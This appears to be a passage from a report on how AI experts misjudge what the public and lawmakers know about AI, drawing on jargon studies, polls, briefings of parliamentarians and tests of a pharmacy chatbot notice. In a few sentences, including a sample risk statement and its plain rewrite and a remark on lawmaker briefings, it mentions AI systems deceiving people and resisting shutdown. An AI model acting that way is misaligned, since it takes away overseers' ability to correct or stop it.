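Jargon can also hide that an explanation has failed. Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. In one, some participants read an empty explanation of why some candy sparks when crushed, which amounted to saying that crushing candy can produce light. Others read a version that added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves but explained no more. Adding jargon raised the average satisfaction rating for empty explanations across several topics from about 2.8 to 3.5, although people found them no easier to understand. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" also made empty explanations more satisfying.

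Participants apparently assumed that the unfamiliar words filled the gap. When an explanation already covered every step, adding jargon made it harder to understand and no more satisfying. Asking people to write their own explanation made them less satisfied with the empty ones that contained jargon.

An expert who says that a chatbot gave a false answer "because it hallucinated" has given an empty explanation of this kind, since "hallucinated" just means that it gave a false answer. The listener may nod, and the expert may conclude from this that they judged the audience well. Listeners who realise they are lost may still not ask. The University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds* reports that, in an experiment, younger employees were less likely to seek information when jargon confused them.

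Researchers don't always find that jargon makes explanations more appealing. In three experiments, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) couldn't reproduce an earlier finding that people prefer explanations with irrelevant jargon, such as chemistry terms in an explanation of something biological.

Plain language might make readers too sure of their own judgement. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for this effect among 1,192 readers and didn't find it. Their participants also thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill when the text avoided jargon.

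### Four AI terms

Many readers would have recognised the jargon in these experiments as technical. Of the four AI terms below, that is likely only for "AGI".

| Term | What specialists usually mean | What a listener may think of |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false statement that a model presents as fact | Seeing things that aren't there |
| Alignment | Getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend | Straight wheels or tidy margins |
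| Agent | An AI system that carries out long tasks by itself | A spy, or someone who sells houses |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people | Nothing, or "adjusted gross income" on an American tax form |

Only the misreading of "hallucination" has been measured, in the Searchlight poll. The other misreadings are guesses based on what the words mean elsewhere. If those guesses are right, "agent" is like the climate term "adaptation", which people misread without noticing.

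Specialists don't fully agree on these meanings either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that only a confident wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but finds that just 35% of recent papers on the subject define it that way. A computer scientist listening to a talk about hallucination rates may therefore misunderstand what the speaker measured.

People can also know what a hallucination is and be wrong about its cause. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students, nearly all of whom could describe their experiences with hallucinations. Most attributed hallucinations to the way AI generates text, but many described AI as a research engine that makes something up when it can't find the answer in its database. A lecturer who assumed engineers already knew how chatbots work would have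 left out the explanation these students needed.

The mistake affects how students check a chatbot's answers. Some of the students asked the same chatbot for its source, which makes sense if it looked the answer up. But a chatbot that has invented a fact can also invent a source for it. The students mentioned wrong or non-existent sources more often than any other problem.

### Does it matter if a model "thinks"?

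Critics of terms like "hallucination" and "reasoning" worry more about making AI sound as if it has a mind than about confusion over definitions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this concern and cites a study by Petersen and Almor, which found that people divided the blame for harm between an AI and its creators differently depending on whether the AI was described as an agent or an instrument.

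In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of human-like wording. Most of their 815 American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Some versions used human-like language, such as saying that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". Others used neutral wording, in this case "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including who is to blame when it causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace workers.

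The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But another 97 people read articles warning about the dangers of AI, and afterwards they thought worse of its effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. This suggests that people's opinions depend more on a text's content than on whether its verbs make AI sound human.

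Still, Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI, not understanding of how it works. A reader could come to believe that a language model thinks like a person without changing their mind about who should pay when it causes harm. They also excluded people who did badly on a reading test, who may have been the most likely to misread the texts. One session may be too short to show an effect that builds over years.

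Many readers think of AI as somewhat human-like before an expert says anything. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors and other responses from Americans over a year and found that they increasingly saw AI as human-like and warm. Writing "the system generates" instead of "the system thinks" may therefore do little to change this view unless the expert also explains what the system does.

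### Keen users often know less

Experts can also misjudge what an audience knows about AI because of its enthusiasm. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and roughly two-thirds or more of each group said yes. The researchers also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all of them chose customers who knew more about AI.

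Tully and colleagues found the opposite in most of their own studies. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how far they would use a chatbot to write four assignments, on a scale from not using it (1) to submitting its work unchanged (5). The average response fell by about 0.05 for each extra correct answer, or half a point for every ten. Test scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in responses, so many students didn't fit this pattern.

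The researchers think that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. In another of their studies, with 1,000 people, those who knew less did report more awe, even though they also feared AI more and thought it less capable. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotions or a sense of humour, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. That may help explain why AI experts, who often use AI for programming, use it so much.

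These studies compared people who already differed in what they knew, so they don't show that teaching someone how a chatbot works would make them less keen on it. But they do suggest that an expert shouldn't assume eager users already know the basics. The executives' plan could go wrong in the same way, because a company that expects its keenest customers to be well informed may write instructions that many of them can't follow.

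### Rewriting a sentence about AI risk

Suppose a safety researcher is writing for a reader who thinks that chatbots look up their answers in a database. The researcher's first draft, invented here, is typical of how specialists write to one another:

> As labs scale agents toward AGI, misaligned systems may resist shutdown because of instrumental convergence.

This reader could look up every term and still find the sentence absurd, because a database has no reason to resist anything. A version for them might read:

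> A chatbot composes its answers using patterns it learned from huge amounts of text, even when it has searched the web first. It doesn't fetch them from a list that somebody wrote. Companies are building similar systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and some hope to build one that can do nearly any job as well as a person. Nobody writes down everything such a system will aim for, so it could end up pursuing something its makers never wanted. Staying switched on would make it more likely to succeed, so it might try to stop people from turning it off.

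The new opening corrects the reader's mistake before mentioning any danger. It includes "even when it has searched the web first" so that a reader who has seen a chatbot search the web won't dismiss the correction as false.

The rewrite replaces "agents" with "systems that carry out long tasks by themselves", so that readers don't picture a person. It replaces "AGI" with a description of what companies hope to build, because the reader doesn't need the abbreviation to follow the argument. It also changes "labs" to "companies", since a reader might imagine a university laboratory.

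"Misaligned" becomes "pursuing something its makers never wanted". The same sentence explains how this could happen without anyone intending it.

The rewrite replaces "instrumental convergence" with the one example that matters here, staying switched on, so it loses the other subgoals the term covers, such as getting money or computing power. The words "could" and "might" keep the uncertainty of the original "may", because a clearer warning shouldn't also sound more certain.

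The new version is 105 words long, seven times the length of the old one. For a reader who already knows that chatbots compose their answers, the researcher could cut the first two sentences and use the space to explain why a system might pursue aims that nobody gave it. If that reader is like the laypeople in Freiburg, they would learn more from this explanation than from the sentences it replaced.

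## How does it affect AI policy and the industry's standing with the public?

A confusing explanation matters more when the listener is a lawmaker, who may have to vote on AI even without understanding the explanation. Lawmakers can also misjudge what voters want, and AI companies can misjudge why people object to them. There is some evidence for each problem, but none of it shows a misjudgment leading to a law. It is also unclear how much the public's hostility to AI depends on what people know, since they may understand what the companies are doing and dislike it.

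### Lawmakers in the briefing room

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the best first-hand account of what lawmakers know about AI. It describes meetings that ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), held with members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80–85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant that they occasionally used a chatbot for a task such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone has time to read about AI.

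Some of what policymakers believed about AI would affect how they voted. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

By February 2026, the number of briefings had doubled. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to. Many American adults would presumably be surprised too, since many in the Searchlight poll thought programmers write an AI's rules.

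The same post quotes an American campaigner, who writes as Mass_Driver, about visits to congressional offices. One member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works. The director of a member's local office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. At least five offices were surprised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, but that is a gap in legal knowledge that many AI engineers probably share.

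These accounts show that lawmakers often know little about AI, but they don't show that AI experts expect them to know more. García Martínez does warn briefers against terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", which suggests that some use them without explanation. But other experts have low expectations of lawmakers. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, about an expert who had watched congressional hearings, concluded that legislators knew nothing about the technology, and doubted that they could regulate it.

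ControlAI's clearest example of a misjudgement went the other way. People working in Parliament underestimated their own colleagues' willingness to sign a statement that cites warnings of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. When ControlAI, which was asking lawmakers to back the statement, first showed the wording to several MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met in the first round of briefings signed, and over 100 had done so by February 2026.

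A signature doesn't show that a lawmaker understood the danger. The statement opens with what Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said, and García Martínez found that showing lawmakers those names was more effective than asserting the risk himself. After the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters also began introducing their colleagues, so later signatories may have signed partly because they trusted the person who introduced them. The estimate of what lawmakers knew is also weak evidence, because it comes from a campaigner's impressions of people who agreed to a meeting, not from a quiz.

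The briefings seem to have affected what Parliament discusses. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In July 2026, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* reported growing support among politicians in London for doing so. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced. However, bills that individual members introduce without the government very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

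### Officials who misjudge voters

A lawmaker who understands AI well may still be wrong about what voters want. Political scientists have tested politicians' perceptions of voters more rigorously than anyone has tested AI experts' perceptions of the public, though the politicians were estimating voters' opinions, not their knowledge. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that American politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were.

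Broockman and Skovron surveyed state politicians and candidates in 2012 and 2014 and compared their 11,803 estimates of public opinion on nine issues with voters' actual views. On some issues, such as gun control, the politicians overestimated support for conservative policies by more than 20 percentage points. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. But the estimates rose and fell closely with real opinion from district to district, so the politicians had fairly good resolution despite their poor calibration.

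Congressional staff have misjudged their constituents' views on policy. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior aides in August 2016 what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. Among the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Within each party, the aides' guesses were usually not clearly related to opinion in their own districts.

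Some of these errors may have nothing to do with working in Congress. Most people underestimate large shares, and support for background checks was between 73% and 95% everywhere. The survey had no comparison group of ordinary voters, and only 101 aides answered, a response rate of 9.6%.

Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health law and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it, which the tendency to guess towards the middle can't explain. Both groups thought their constituents were closer to their own party's position than they were. Unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures also assume that the public agrees with them more than it does, according to research by Alexander Furnas described in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*.

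A newer study suggests that the usual survey questions exaggerate how badly politicians misjudge their constituents' views. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place their average constituent on a left–right scale, and also to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The averages calculated from the drawings were only about half as biased as the single guesses. The politicians tended to start drawing with constituents whose views were close to their own, which fits the false consensus effect.

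Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians heard too much from conservatives, since Republican voters were 39% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of the House in 2008. Dias and colleagues reply that later work hasn't supported this explanation, and that the bias appears in countries with very different political systems.

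Misjudging voters affects policy only if lawmakers would act differently if they knew what voters thought. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues didn't test this. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. But the Niskanen Center describes research by Adam Thal in which politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, and correcting those estimates didn't change the politicians' opinions. Both results could be right, because a politician can vote to please constituents without agreeing with them.

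None of these studies asked about AI, but a plausible guess is that lawmakers underestimate how many voters want it regulated. Several of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Mass_Driver counts 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many presumably worked on other subjects. In an experiment by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, aides were more likely to consider a letter representative of their constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. Testing the guess would require asking lawmakers to estimate voters' views on AI.

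### The backlash of 2026

AI companies' problem with the public became much more visible in 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on a single day in April, both citing their investment in AI. By June, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. People also objected to new data centres and rising power bills. VandeHei and Allen report that by September, AI companies feared both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres. After a resignation from Anthropic in September, even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had championed the race with China, said AI needed guardrails.

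The companies struggled to answer because they had to explain both what AI can do today and what they expect it to become. VandeHei and Allen imagine a manager who uses AI mainly for searches and emails, and an Anthropic employee who watches it improve every day, including models nobody outside the company has tried. If the company says today's AI will transform the manager's life, the manager thinks of the emails and doesn't see why it matters. If the company says future AI will be vastly more powerful, the manager asks why it is racing to build it. A company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars sounds hypocritical or seems to be using fear as marketing.

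Only the first of these reactions depends on what the manager knows. A demonstration of an unreleased model might change that reaction, but it wouldn't show why a company should build something it considers dangerous.

Some critics blame the industry's messaging. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, argues that companies had an attractive story about freeing people from drudgery and spoiled it with fearmongering. The article cites a June 2026 Pew poll in which 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. But the figure had already reached 51% by August 2024, so nearly all of the rise came before the events of 2026. Those events may have given people specific things to oppose without making many more of them worried overall.

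Companies can also misjudge which worries matter most. When Anthropic showed Americans a list of 20 possible harms, 64% said they were worried about job losses, more than chose any other harm. Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of these, 27% wrote about losing human abilities and connections, and only 9%, or about 5% of all adults, mentioned jobs. A company that saw only one of these surveys might address a worry that most people don't think of first, or ignore one that most people share.

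The worry about human abilities surprised Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yam for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin said few people in the AI industry would call it their top worry, because they think of AI as empowering people. He had also expected the public to find AI overhyped, but 36% said people were making too little of it and only 21% said too much. Wiblin is one person, but this is a rare case of an AI insider comparing an expectation about the public with a poll.

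### Is the gap about trust instead?

Even if AI experts estimated the public's knowledge perfectly, they could still face a backlash, because people may want different things from AI or distrust those who control it. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts who assume that the other 83% need a better explanation are applying the deficit model.

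Some of this gap may reflect real differences in how AI will affect the two groups. McClain and colleagues report that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since an engineer whose salary depends on AI and a call-centre worker whose employer plans to replace staff with it can reasonably expect different things from it.

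The two groups may also read the same question differently. Yam pointed out that Pew's question about AI judging whether two people could fall in love made Wiblin think of dating app algorithms, which wouldn't occur to many people. In the same way, 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans, but Wiblin suggested that the experts had pictured AI escaping control while others had pictured lost jobs or weaker relationships.

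Forecasts about truck drivers' jobs provide some of the best evidence that knowledge helps explain why experts and the public disagree about AI. Experts were generally less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39% versus 64%), yet 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts' general optimism can't explain why they were more pessimistic about this job. They may have known more about self-driving vehicles.

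Anthropic's survey also found that people were more willing to use AI for the kinds of work they thought it did well. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A third of the public told Pew they weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them, so new information could still change their answer.

The briefings also fit this explanation, since many lawmakers acted after a 45-minute meeting on a subject they had barely considered. But they came away wanting stricter rules, so knowing more may not make people friendlier to AI companies.

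**The case for values and trust.** Experts share some of the public's main complaints. In the 2024 surveys, 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and more than half had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Ignorance of AI can't be the main reason for wanting stricter rules if most experts want them too.

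Experts also disagree with one another. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. These groups may specialise in different parts of AI, but they all work on or study it, so a basic lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

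More of the experts were men than women, but this explains little of their disagreement with the public. With equal numbers, about 50% of the experts would have been positive, and the gap would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

Using AI doesn't stop people from wanting oversight either. In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day for both work and personal life. They were less likely than others to want AI slowed or stopped, but 74% of them thought the government should be involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. Even for the tasks at which people rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, yet Gottfried and colleagues found in 2026 that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

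People also trust some groups more than others to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to do so, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. An AI company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own industry's unpopularity, and other polls have found similar distrust. In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government's ability to regulate it. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government rose from 54% in 2024 to 74%, according to Good Morning America. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president over that period, which probably explains more of the increase than what Democrats learned about AI.

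Trust therefore seems a better explanation than knowledge for why people want AI regulated and doubt the companies. Knowledge may explain narrower disagreements, such as the one over truck drivers. Neither fully explains the gap in optimism, because these surveys mostly compare people who differ not only in what they know but also in income, occupation and much else.

Yam thinks experts should pay attention to such surveys in either case. Much of the debate about AI is among insiders, while about half of American adults don't have a college degree and may never encounter the discussions on campuses. Public approval and trust also affect which problems policymakers tackle, and a company would want to know if a "techlash" was coming. Yam didn't predict one, because many people were still unsure and a single dramatic success or disaster could change their views.

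### How to tell the two apart

Three studies would help to separate the explanations. The table shows what each would find if one of them were mainly right.

| Study | If knowledge explains the gap | If values and trust explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare experts with adults who score equally well on an AI quiz | Both groups are about equally optimistic | The experts are still much more optimistic |
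| Teach a random half of a sample how AI works and what it can do | Their views move towards the experts' | Their views barely change |
| Describe identical safety tests, run either by an AI company or by independent experts | Approval is about the same | Approval is higher for the independent tests |

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 25% of the adults with expert-level quiz scores expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Knowledge would then account for only about 8 points of the 39-point gap between the public and the experts. Even 8 points could be too high, because adults who do well on such a quiz may also have jobs that AI is likely to help. The teaching experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who is taught more.

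None of these studies would show whether misjudging the public affects policy. To test this, researchers could ask lawmakers to estimate how many of their constituents want AI regulated, and how many know that nobody writes an AI's rules by hand. They could then give the true figures to a randomly chosen half of the lawmakers and compare how the two groups vote on later AI bills and explain their votes. Learning that most constituents want stricter rules might change how lawmakers vote, while learning that few people know how AI develops its behaviour might change only how they explain their votes.

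## What makes experts' estimates more accurate?

The study proposed in the last section would correct lawmakers' estimates by giving them the true figures. Most other remedies researchers have tried, such as warning people about the curse of knowledge, have done little. Experts seem to estimate more accurately when they learn something specific about their audience, though the evidence comes from students and computer advisers, not AI experts.

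### Trying harder

Tullis and Feder cite three studies that suggest knowing about the curse of knowledge isn't enough to overcome it. Pohl and Hell found in 1996 that warning people about the bias didn't reduce it. Damen and colleagues found in 2020 that telling people to focus on someone else's perspective didn't help either. In 1995, Kennedy found that rewards and punishments failed to reduce the bias in accounting decisions, much as Camerer and colleagues had found when they paid students for close guesses. Telling Fischhoff's students to answer as if they didn't know the ending had also made little difference.

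These failures may occur partly because people who are warned about a bias learn its direction but not its size. Suppose an engineer guesses that 60% of adults know how a chatbot produces an answer, then remembers that experts tend to guess too high. They might lower the guess to 55%, which is still about twice the 28% in the Searchlight poll, or to 10%, which would lead them to explain too much. Paying the engineer for accuracy would motivate them to think harder but wouldn't give them any new information.

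Warnings may still be worth giving. These studies measured people's judgements, not what they did next. An engineer who distrusts their own guess may be more willing to look up a survey or show a draft to someone.

### How long will a beginner need?

In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds examined how well people predict the time beginners need to learn a task, such as saving and deleting a voicemail on a mobile phone. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time, according to a blog post by OpenSesame, an online training company.

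Hinds tried to improve the experts' predictions by asking them to think back to when they were learning the task and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither helped. The experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did, so they hadn't forgotten any, but they misjudged how hard each step would be. Similarly, an engineer might remember to tell new users to check a chatbot's answers without realising that many of them don't know how.

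The post also recommends working out everything a beginner has to remember and understand before they can do the task. It cites no test of this method, and the method resembles the list of problems, which didn't work. If expertise makes predictions worse, asking someone who learned the task recently is more promising.

### Replacing memory with facts

Thinking back may have failed because people remember their own past badly. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld asked college students to predict how long they would take to count paper in one experiment and to write an essay in another. The students' predictions were more accurate when the researchers first told them how long they had taken on a similar task.

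These students predicted their own performance, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging other people. In the experiment by Camerer and colleagues, the students had a task closer to an expert's, and feedback didn't help them.

The difference may be how much people can learn from one answer about the next. A company's earnings can turn out higher or lower than people predicted, so knowing the result could make a student's guess of their prediction too high for one company and too low for another. A student who guessed too high once couldn't fix the next guess by lowering it. But the curse of knowledge always raises an expert's estimate of what the public knows, so an expert might learn how much to subtract. An engineer could test this by writing down a guess before looking up each poll result, then checking after ten or twenty whether the errors were shrinking.

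### Showing advisers what the listener knows

The best evidence for any remedy comes from experiments in which experts saw information about the person they were advising. Before the Freiburg team gave experts false ratings of laypeople's knowledge, it tested whether true ratings help. *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge for Giving Adaptive Explanations?* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004) studied 60 pairs of students in which a computer science student advised a psychology or humanities student by typed messages.

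The laypeople first took tests of their computer and internet knowledge. They also explained two technical terms, such as "applet", related to each question they would ask. Some advisers saw the layperson's results on five-point scales from "low" to "high", and others saw no results. A third group unknowingly saw the results of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The laypeople wrote answers to six questions before and after the advice, and each answer was marked from 0 to 3.

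| Average per pair | True results | No results | Another person's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in marks per answer | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.15 | 4.35 | 4.70 |
| Follow-up questions showing confusion | 1.75 | 3.80 | 3.85 |

Laypeople whose advisers saw their true results learned about 50% more than those whose advisers saw none, and asked half as many questions. Part of the difference in learning arose because the true-results group knew slightly less beforehand (0.46 marks compared with 0.68). After the advice, that group scored 1.97 marks and the other scored 1.66, a gap of 0.31 marks, which is smaller than the difference in how much they learned.

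The advisers were used to explaining things, as most had part-time jobs as webmasters, system administrators or computer advisers, Wittwer (2005) reports in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*. They still did better with a few ratings on the screen.

The researchers included another person's results to test whether the ratings worked merely by reminding advisers that they were writing for a layperson. If so, even false ratings should have helped, but they didn't. This fits the failure of warnings, but it isn't a clean test, because the false ratings might have misled advisers enough to cancel a small benefit from the reminder.

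An AI expert could do something similar before a talk by putting three quiz questions on the sign-up form. In an earlier Freiburg experiment, having laypeople rate their own computer knowledge also improved learning and halved the number of replies. But people judge their knowledge of AI by very different standards, so a speaker would probably learn more by asking them what a chatbot does when it answers than by asking how well they understand AI.

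Tullis and Feder mention other research in which people predicted more accurately when they had good information about a particular person. They also note that how accurately teachers judge their students depends on what they know about them, and that short tests during a course can affect this accuracy.

### Looking up the number

A writer addressing the whole public can't test every reader, but can look up what a survey found. Looking it up mainly corrects a guess that is too high or too low overall. A figure is useful only for the question pollsters asked, so the writer should note the wording, the date and who answered.

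Often no survey covers the term a writer wants to use, but related results can still help the writer estimate how well known it is compared with other terms. For example, many machine learning specialists barely know the term "scalable oversight", so a writer can safely assume that far fewer members of the public know it than know "hallucination", and can define it even if they use "hallucination" without defining it.

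### Testing a notice on ten customers

A survey can't show whether a particular text works. To find that out, the writer has to ask people from the intended audience to read the text and restate it. Experts don't seem to check understanding unprompted. Wittwer and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Alty and Coombs in which computer advisers met their clients face to face but rarely tried to find out what the clients already knew or whether they were following. The clients often didn't understand the advice.

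Suppose a pharmacy is adding a chatbot to its website, and an engineer has drafted this notice for customers:

> This assistant can hallucinate. Its answers are grounded in retrieved sources, but users should verify critical information.

The engineer first lists what customers should understand and guesses how many out of ten will understand each point. Ten customers then read the notice, put it away and explain it in their own words. Someone other than the engineer interviews them, so that they don't feel they are criticising the writer's work. The interviewer doesn't ask whether the notice was clear, because confused customers may still say yes.

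Customers might also repeat the notice without understanding it, so the interviewer asks what they would do if the chatbot said two medicines were safe to take together. The table shows, with invented figures, how the test might turn out.

| What customers should understand | Engineer's guess | First notice | Revised notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer may be false | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| This can happen even after a web search | 8 | 3 | 8 |
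| They should check with someone else | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The engineer guessed too high by four customers in ten, on average, and by more on the last two points. The interviews show why. Several customers thought "grounded in retrieved sources" meant that a pharmacist had approved the answers. Others said they would "verify" an answer by asking the chatbot if it was sure. The engineer rewrites the notice:

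> This chatbot sometimes gives false answers, even when it has searched the web. No pharmacist has checked its answers. Ask a pharmacist before you act on an answer about medicines. Asking the chatbot if it is sure is not enough.

Ten new customers read this version, because the original ten have already thought about the subject and would find any notice easier.

Ten readers are enough to find most common misreadings. If a share p of customers misread the notice in the same way, the chance that at least one of n readers will do so is

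1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fifth of customers misread a text, a group of ten readers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one who misreads it. But ten readers are too few to measure how common the misreading is. If four out of ten understand a point, the true share among all customers could easily be 20% or 60%.

The engineer also has to recognise a misreading when they hear one. *Diagnosis and repair?*, by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, describes two problems that earlier research found among tutors and other advisers. These advisers generally don't notice how a layperson's understanding differs from the correct account, and when they do, they may give the correct information without explaining what the layperson got wrong. The revised notice avoids the second problem by directly addressing both of the customers' mistakes.

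### What a jargon checker misses

Software can flag some jargon without feedback from readers. A word-frequency tool checks how often each word in a draft appears in a large collection of ordinary writing, such as news articles, and highlights the rare ones. This helps experts find jargon they can't easily spot themselves, because words they use every day no longer look unusual to them.

Such a tool would probably flag "hallucinate" in the pharmacy's first notice. It would probably miss "grounded", which caused more trouble in the invented test, because that word is common in news stories about aircraft. A person has to notice that it has a special meaning here. The tool could also stop flagging "hallucinate" as journalists write more about AI and the word becomes more common, even if readers haven't learned what it means.

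Replacing rare words may also leave a sentence too abstract to follow. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge* reports a talk in which the psychologist Steven Pinker criticised a description of an experiment for using terms such as "stimulus" and "poststimulus event". The researchers had tapped people on the arm, and later taps changed where people felt the earlier ones. Pinker argued that readers who can picture the taps can follow the reasoning and consider other explanations, so the concrete version is also more scientific. A tool might flag "poststimulus", but it couldn't supply concrete details such as the taps on the arm.

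### Hearing the public's questions

All these methods start with something the expert wants to explain, but experts can also be wrong about what people want to know, as the officials in the GM food dispute were. One way to find out is a citizens' jury or assembly, in which a group chosen to resemble the wider public hears from experts and questions them, often over several days. An AI engineer who planned to explain how a chatbot predicts words might find that most questions are about who can read people's conversations with it.

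Contact with the public isn't enough to make experts' estimates accurate, since doctors talk to patients every day and still misjudge what they understand. A jury may work better because its members have time to ask questions and a reason to admit when they don't follow. But jurors learn as they go, so their questions on the last day reveal less about the general public than those on the first. People who spend a weekend discussing AI may also be unusually interested in it. Researchers could test whether a jury improves experts' estimates by asking the experts to guess the results of a public quiz before and after taking part.

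### When a better estimate isn't enough

Individual readers can differ from even a perfectly estimated average. In the Freiburg experiment, laypeople's scores on the internet test typically differed from the average by about 2.3 points out of 10, so an adviser who knew only the average would have misjudged a typical layperson by that much. Using a randomly chosen person's score instead would typically produce a larger error, about 2.3 × √2, or 3.3 points. The poor results with another person's scores therefore don't show that averages are useless, although an adviser who knew the layperson's true score would avoid this error.

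Differences within the public can matter just as much for AI. Older people are much less likely than young adults to have heard of chatbots, so a single explanation for both groups will probably include too little for one or too much for the other. A writer can reduce the problem by briefly defining a term where it first appears and linking to a longer explanation, so that people who know the term lose only a second or two.

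Figures about AI also go out of date quickly. At the recent rate of growth, a year-old figure for chatbot use would be off by at least as much as the curse of knowledge typically skews estimates in the laboratory. The pharmacy would need to retest its notice if the chatbot began doing something new, such as ordering prescriptions.

A better estimate of what people know also doesn't give them a reason to trust the expert. A customer might understand the pharmacy's notice and still refuse to use the chatbot because they don't want the company to keep a record of their illnesses. Rewriting the notice wouldn't change their mind, but a promise to delete the conversations might, if they believed it.
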